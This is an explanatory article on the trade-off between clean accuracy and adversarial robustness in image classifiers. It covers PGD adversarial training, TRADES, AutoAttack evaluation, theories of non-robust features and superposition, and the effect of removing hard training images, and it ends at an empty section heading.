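# Removing hard training images: clean accuracy against adversarial robustness in image classification

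## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of training images

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It learns from a training set of labelled pictures, and its developers measure its accuracy on a separate test set. An attacker can change the answer of nearly any such network by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some training methods reduce this weakness, but they usually also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The choice of training pictures also affects this trade-off. Leaving out the ones that are hardest to learn can make a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

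An adversarial example is an altered image that fools a network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. If a network correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$, another valid image $z$ is adversarial for that network at $x$ when the network assigns $z$ to any other class and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The budget and the distance measure together make up the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do.

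Most work on the subject measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255. A colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all of these numbers by up to 8 each. A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients from them, while in a black-box attack the weights are hidden.

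Suppose a network classifies 87 of 100 unaltered test images correctly. Its clean accuracy, which many papers call "standard" or "natural" accuracy, is 87%. An attacker then alters those 87 images within the budget and causes the network to misclassify 35 of them. The network still classifies the other 52 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 52%. The 13 images it got wrong without an attack also count as wrong under attack, because the attacker is free to change nothing, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The 35 images are classified correctly when unaltered but lie within $\epsilon$ of the network's decision boundary, the border in the space of images where its answer switches from one class to another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of such images the boundary error. A change in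 training can therefore raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, provided that it shrinks the group of 35 by more than it adds to the 13.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, the loss $L$ being a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

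$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any perturbation $\delta$ in $S$ can cause, where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, so adversarial training seeks the weights that make this worst-case loss smallest on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, over the training set).

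Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10 they set the budget to 8 and took seven steps of size 2. One colour value, originally 120, goes through the procedure like this:

1. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget. The value may begin anywhere from 112 to 128; say it begins at 125.
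2. The network classifies the altered image, and backpropagation yields the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. (Training uses the same machinery to get the gradient with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed.)
3. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient. If a higher value would raise the loss, it adds 2, which gives 127. Otherwise it subtracts 2.
4. Any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted one. This is the projection. The value 127 is fine as it stands, but a second step upwards would give 129, and the projection would return it to 128.

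One step is $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. After the last step, the altered image replaces the original in the training batch, keeping the original label, and training updates the weights as usual. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of the full size $\epsilon$. It needs much less computation, but for large $\epsilon$ the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

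The case for using PGD to approximate the true maximum is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. Danskin's theorem implies that updating the weights using the gradient at the inner maximum reduces the outer objective, though its conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

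According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is more than ten times slower than ordinary training. It also reduced clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues propose TRADES, a method whose loss has two terms. The first trains the network to predict the label of the unaltered image, and the second penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on its worst perturbed version. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight on the second term from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

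### Why the test attack matters

Robust accuracy is easy to overstate. Papers report the share of test images on which a particular attack failed, but an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. With the same weights, test images and perturbation budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

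More steps are not always the cure. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, and this gradient shrinks towards zero when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1. Computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to produce the effect, although it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein ran into this with a published CIFAR-10 defence whose clean accuracy was 81.30%. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss brought it down only to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks brought it down to 40.22%. (Its designers, to their credit, had reported 43.17%.)

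That combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that testers would not have to tune the attacks themselves. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting with large steps, then halving them when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a gap among the top scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients.

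An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. In the example of the hundred test images, if one attack makes the model misclassify 31 of the 87 it had classified correctly and another does so for 29, with 25 in common, the two together cause 35 to be misclassified. Robust accuracy is then 56% against the first attack alone and 52% against both.

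Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. This is the right way to treat it, because its result is still an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy.

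AutoAttack has nevertheless become the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it, citing its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks.

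A later alternative is adaptive auto attack, or A³, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. It adapts its starting directions to the network under test instead of drawing them uniformly at random, and it stops attacking images that look too hard to break. Liu and colleagues claim that it gave lower robust accuracies than earlier attacks in every case they tried, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. The choice of attack can change the result considerably. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.44% under PGD and 51.80% under A³. Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only where the attack and budget match.

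### The image collections

Four data sets account for most of the experiments.

| Data set | Contents | Training images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | finer categories, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| SVHN | house-number digits from Google Street View, 32×32 pixels | 73,257 | 26,032 | 10 |
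| ImageNet | larger photographs of many kinds | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has only 500, a difference that matters when images are removed. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein test at the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. Computing time probably explains much of the preference for the small datasets. Lee and colleagues report that 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 47 hours on a single GPU.

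### Deleting, editing and relaxing

Data curation covers any deliberate decision about what a network trains on, including several practices that have little else in common.

In deletion, researchers score every training image for difficulty or some other property, then remove whole images from one end of the ranking. Many papers call this pruning, a word that elsewhere in machine learning means removing weights from a network.

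Editing keeps the images but changes their pixels to remove certain patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a "robustified" training set this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ordinary training on this set, without adversarial attacks, produced robust classifiers.

Training can also keep all the images but require the network to fit them less strictly. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1. Label smoothing sets a lower target, such as 0.9, and divides the remainder among the other classes, about 0.011 each on CIFAR-10. Memorizing the label of an odd image then brings less benefit. A related method gives that image's loss a smaller weight, and a weight of zero has the same effect as removing the image.

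"Non-robust" can describe either examples, which deletion removes, or features, which editing changes. A non-robust example is an image that a given network classifies correctly but that an attacker can easily push over the decision boundary. The 35 breakable images counted above are non-robust examples. Whether an image is non-robust depends as much on the network and the attacker's budget as on the image itself, and retraining the network moves the boundary.

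A non-robust feature is a pattern that many images share and that predicts their class until an attacker alters it. For a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. The feature is useful if the average of $y\cdot g(x)$ over the data is at least some $\rho>0$. It is robust if the average is still at least some $\gamma\geq 0$ when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation $\delta$ for each image, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y\cdot g(x+\delta)]\geq\gamma$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) restates the definition and calls a useful feature non-robust if it fails this condition for every $\gamma\geq 0$.

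These are averages over a whole distribution of images, so one image isn't enough to determine whether a feature is robust. Deleting an image also removes everything in it, including patterns that would have survived an attack. And a successful attack on an image doesn't always exploit a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are flaws in one particular set of weights. The claim that hard training images are rich in non-robust features therefore needs separate evidence.

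### The result to explain

Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When they left out the 10,000 hardest, a fifth of the set, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network rose from 51.80% to 53.36% and its clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Per hundred test images, the number misclassified without an attack rose from about 13 to about 15, while the number classified correctly until attacked fell from about 35 to about 31. The gain in robust accuracy is small, roughly a third of the gap between the PGD and A³ results for the network trained on all the data, but it runs against the usual expectation that adding correctly labelled data helps. It remains to be explained what those 10,000 images contributed to clean accuracy and why training on them made the network easier to fool.

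## Features that help accuracy but break under attack

A pattern can predict an image's class very well and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. If part of a network's clean accuracy comes from such patterns, training that stops the network from using them should lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy. This is the best-known explanation of the trade-off. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues put it in a form simple enough to calculate with in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

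### One strong feature and many weak ones

Their model replaces images with lists of numbers. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers that serve as its features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of the $d$ weak features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a small number $\eta$ times the label.

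With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature matches it 95% of the time, so a developer who cared only about clean accuracy would be right to use the average.

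Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which is the mean it would have in the opposite class. The average now gives the right answer 0.13% of the time. Each change is small compared with the feature's random spread of 1, so no single value looks unusual afterwards. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, and a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

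A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with $\epsilon\geq 2\eta$. For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A clean error of 1% caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a clean error of 4% caps it at 76%. At a clean error of 5% the cap is 95%, which the strong feature alone attains.

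The proof is short. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, and any answer it gives is right for only one of them. Let $e_r$ be its error rate on unaltered examples with a right strong feature, and $e_w$ its error rate on those with a wrong one. Then

$$\text{clean error}=p\,e_r+(1-p)\,e_w,\qquad \text{accuracy under this attack}=p\,e_w+(1-p)\,e_r.$$

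For a given clean error, robust accuracy is highest when every error falls on the rare examples whose strong feature is wrong. With $p=0.95$, a clean error of 1% allows an error rate of $e_w=0.2$ on those examples, so accuracy under attack is at most $0.95\times 0.2=19\%$. This bound follows from the data distribution, so collecting more examples from the same distribution does not raise it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with slightly stronger weak features and $p$ up to 0.975, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, and both accuracies are then $p$.

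They also looked for this pattern in real data, using the handwritten digits 5 and 7 from MNIST with each pixel as a feature. For a linear classifier, a feature should help under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about $\epsilon$. As predicted, the adversarially trained classifier did not use pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy.

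On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% after ordinary training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% as the training budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. We would expect this drop if a larger budget made more features unusable. But the results support that explanation only loosely, because nobody can list a deep network's features and check them.

### From numbers to photographs

Ilyas and colleagues applied the idea to photographs, using the definitions of useful, robust and non-robust features given earlier. They also scaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the features' scores, their averages of $y\cdot g(x)$, comparable. In the example above, an attack lowers the strong feature's score from 0.90 to 0.84, and lowers the score of the weak features' average from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its score without an attack.

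Because nobody can list all the features of a photograph, Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations in a trained network's next-to-last layer as the features the network uses. This let them alter a training set so that only some features still predicted the label.

### Editing images to keep robust features

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. They then paired each training image, say a frog, with another picked at random, perhaps a truck. Over 1,000 gradient steps, they adjusted the truck image's pixels until the network's next-to-last layer responded to it almost as it had to the frog, and they labeled the result "frog". Because they picked the truck at random, whatever remains of it cannot help predict the label. The features that do predict the label are approximately those the adversarially trained network uses. The gradient steps might also alter other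 features by accident, but Ilyas and colleagues assume that they don't. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network.

They measured the size of an attack by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by a little over 1/255.

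| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Originals | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Edited to match the adversarially trained network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Edited to match the ordinary network (control) | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

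Editing the training images lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and raised robust accuracy by about 44 points at the smaller budget. Adversarial training on the original images did better on both measures, and the editing itself requires an adversarially trained network, so nobody would choose editing as a defence. The result matters as evidence because Ilyas and colleagues changed the images but kept the ordinary training procedure, so the gain in robustness must have come from the data.

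The missing non-robust features probably explain only part of the 10-point drop. The control set should have kept everything that an ordinary network uses, but training on it still lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Much of the loss may occur because edited images differ from real ones. This difference also lowered robust accuracy, which at the smaller budget was 62.49% on test images edited in the same way, about 14 points higher than on real ones.

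Researchers also disagree about how robust the classifier was. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, and its accuracy hardly changed. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack with the $\ell_\infty$ norm and found only limited robustness. Some weakness was to be expected, because Ilyas and colleagues had trained the network used to make the edited images against $\ell_2$ attacks, but the result means that the edited images gave no general protection.

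### Relabelling images so that only non-robust features help

The edited set shows that removing features can make a classifier more robust. For the trade-off, it matters just as much whether the fragile features were any use in the first place. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class on the CIFAR-10 list, so that every cat had the target "deer".
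3. They perturbed the image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so that the network would classify it as the target.
4. They gave the image the target as its label. A person still sees a cat, now labelled "deer".

They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set with the true labels. A network that had learned nothing would score about 10%. Training on the random-target set gave 63.3%, and training on the next-class set gave 43.7%, against 95.3% for the original images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

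In the next-class set, a network that learned the visible shapes would learn that things shaped like cats are deer, and it would get nearly every test image wrong. To recognize a test cat, it has to learn from the images labelled "cat", which all show birds with a faint perturbation added. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the network against the next-class labels, it matched only 16.2% of them, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the shapes. They also built the set using an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on this version matched 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the next-class labels.

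The same idea explains why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set. The more a design learned from that set, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled it.

### Leaks, distillation and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies. The experimental results held up, but there was disagreement about what they meant. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports several successful replications, two of them by researchers who were initially sceptical, and no failed ones.

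Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the relabelled images contained robust features. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attack budget allows a change of 0.1. Random labels don't correlate with the feature, but an attack towards "cat" raises it by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" lowers it by 0.1, and a network can learn from that small difference. Goh trained a linear classifier using only features he could prove robust. It reached 23.5% on the random-target set, well above chance, so leakage accounts for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which matches the ImageNet result, not the CIFAR-10 one.) On the next-class set the same classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

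Eric Wallace, another commenter, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, such as another network's errors. On this view, the relabelled images pass on the features the first network learned, just as a small network can learn from a large one's outputs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed with this description but did not consider it an objection, because passing on the first network's features would not produce good results on real test images unless those features were useful there. Their reply seems to me to show that useful features exist, but it leaves open how natural or important those features are.

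Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. Ordinary PGD pushes an image towards the target class, and on the way it may add something that really belongs to that class, such as a bluer background when the target is "airplane". To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ on the same task as the network under attack, $f$. With $t$ as the target and $y$ as the true class, his attack minimizes

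$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big],$$

so it looks for an image that $f$ assigns to the target while the other ten still classify it correctly. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm and a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table gives the share of test images that the new network assigned to the true class or the next class.

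| Experiment | Perturbations | Budget | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | PGD | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | his own | ℓ2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | his own | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from his own perturbations, so the examples built with them are "adversarial bugs" in the sense of *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's other flaws won't make it robust. They also pointed out that networks trained on their next-class set follow the perturbations more than the shapes. That holds for the two $\ell_2$ experiments with PGD, but the shapes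 had the larger effect with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

Nakkiran's second experiment bears more directly on the choice of training images. He generated all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise and mislabeled 10% of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The pictures contain no fragile pattern that predicts the label, so the vulnerability must have come from fitting the wrong labels.

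Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a function that matches it on every natural image but fails under attack. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related case, a "contaminated" feature that mixes a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such mixtures, but their next-class experiment is evidence against them as the explanation. An attack on a contaminated feature would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would fail on real test images. The experiment is therefore better evidence for useful fragile features than the definition is.

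### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful outside the task that produced them. They used the editing method described above to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, with 200 classes. They trained networks on each version using ordinary training with labels and three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on unedited images.

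On Tiny-ImageNet with ordinary training, the robust version scored 0.880 on this measure and the non-robust version scored 0.645. With a diffusion model, the scores were 0.861 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, the robust version scored at least 0.791 with all four methods, while the non-robust version scored as low as 0.307. Adversarial examples made for one way of learning also rarely worked against another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and have little to do with what the images show.

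This is a serious objection to calling them features of the data without qualification. It matters less for the trade-off in image classifiers that learn from labels, because there the shortcuts do raise accuracy on new test images and fail under attack. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels on the robust version were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Both results suggest that robustness depends on the learning method as well as on the data.

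### Superposition

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness to how a network stores its features. They start from the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few occur in any one image. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations. A hundred directions in a 20-dimensional space can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This overlap is called interference, and the arrangement is called superposition.

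On ordinary images the interference stays small, and the network can learn to suppress it, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to "dog", but raising all 50 adds 1.0, even if nothing in the image looks like a dog.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature occurred, which controls how many features the network packs in. More crowded networks were generally easier to attack, except when features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the crowding, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained ones.

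The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different budgets. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and measured how well these could rebuild the original activations. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so only the toy networks show that superposition causes vulnerability.

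This account explains the loss of clean accuracy differently. A network gains capacity by packing features together, so one that has to avoid interference can represent fewer features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the same trade-off between capacity and interference, and leaves open whether networks suppress interference or use it. The account can also accommodate the relabelling experiment. In Gorton and Lewis's reading, a second network can learn from the perturbations because they contain combinations of features that the first network uses. If so, a feature that is robust by itself could become easy to attack because of the other features packed with it, and editing the images would address only part of the problem.

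### What this implies for deleting images

The data experiments above all changed features, either by selecting pixels, as on MNIST, or by editing the images. Deletion instead removes whole images. Removing images at random leaves every feature about as well correlated with the label as before, so deletion can change what a network learns by altering these correlations only if the deleted images differ from the rest.

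The model of Tsipras and colleagues suggests one such difference. Among 1,000 training examples with $p=0.95$, the strong feature contradicts the label in about 50. A classifier that relies on the strong feature gets those 50 wrong, and only the weak features can correct it. If those examples are removed, the strong feature alone fits all the rest. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy on new examples, compared with 99.87% and 0.13% for one that averaged the weak features. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10 also lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. However, ordinary training might still use the weak features, since they predict the remaining labels as well as before.

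The model matches the CIFAR-10 experiment less well than it seems to, because the CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained. In the model, adversarial training already gives the weak features no weight, so deleting the 50 examples would change neither clean nor robust accuracy. Something else must account for the gain in robustness. One possible explanation, based on Nakkiran's black and white pictures, is that a network can become easy to attack by fitting labels that its useful features contradict. Lee and colleagues combine the two ideas, using the definitions of robust and non-robust features to analyse how networks memorize hard images.

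In the model, the weak features of the 50 contradictory examples have the same distribution as everyone else's. These examples differ only in having a strong feature that points the wrong way, so the model also doesn't support the simple claim that hard images are full of non-robust features. Deleting a photograph discards both kinds of feature, so the effect depends on why the image was hard. Removing a dog mislabelled as a cat should make a network more robust without reducing clean accuracy, but removing a real cat photographed from behind may take away one of the few examples that would have helped the network recognize another cat from that angle. A score that counts misclassifications during training can rank the two images equally high.

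## Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the trade-off in their model, regardless of training method or training set size. Photographs may not fit that model. People can still recognize a CIFAR-10 cat after an attack with a budget of 8/255. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, infer from human performance that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarially trained networks still lose clean accuracy. The cause could be the data distribution, the training method, the number of training images or the budget, and papers from 2019 and 2020 argue for each. The cause matters for deletion because removing training images changes neither the test images nor the attacker.

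### Clean errors and boundary errors

Zhang and colleagues start from an identity. Take two classes, $Y=+1$ and $Y=-1$, and a network whose score $f(X)$ is positive when it chooses the first. An example counts towards the robust error if some $X'$ within $\epsilon$ of $X$ has $f(X')Y\leq 0$. Either $f(X)Y\leq 0$ and the network is wrong without an attack, or $f(X)Y>0$ and the image lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. No example belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

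$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The first term on the right is the clean error and the second is the boundary error. In the earlier illustration with a hundred test images, the equation becomes 48 = 13 + 35.

The identity holds for every classifier, including one for which both terms are zero, so it does not establish a conflict. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate one with a one-dimensional example, in which $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the interval is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. With $\epsilon=0.1$ there are ten strips, starting with negative for $x$ below 0.1 and positive for $x$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and makes no clean errors. But every point is within 0.1 of a neighbouring strip, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. For example, an attacker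 can move 0.13, which is positive, to 0.09, which the classifier labels negative. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary to cross, so its clean and robust errors are both 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

The conflict is so severe because the strips are exactly as wide as the budget. If the strips stay 0.1 wide and the budget shrinks to 0.01, only points within 0.01 of an inner edge are vulnerable. There are nine such edges, so the most accurate classifier has a robust error of 18%. The example therefore proves that a conflict is possible, but it does not show whether photographs resemble it.

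TRADES replaces the two errors with quantities that a network can minimize by gradient descent:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a loss that grows as its argument becomes negative, and $X'$ ranges over the images within the budget. The second term is large when an attack can change the sign of the score. It doesn't contain the label, so it pushes the boundary away from an image even if the network misclassifies it. In the strip example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that follows the strips, and a very small one leads to the classifier that always outputs "positive".

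For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss and multiply the second term by $1/\lambda$. The earlier figures for this weight covered only the two ends of the range. Split into the two kinds of error, the CIFAR-10 results look like this:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
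| 3 | 16.2% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 removes about 22 points of boundary error and adds 4 points of clean error. Raising it from 1 to 5 removes 11 more points of boundary error and adds 5 of clean error. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that clean accuracy fell so little because MNIST is an easier task.

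These figures come from one method and one network, and may not be the best possible. With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy under the same attack. Since TRADES did better on both measures, at least a little of the accuracy lost under ordinary adversarial training is due to the method.

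### The distance between classes

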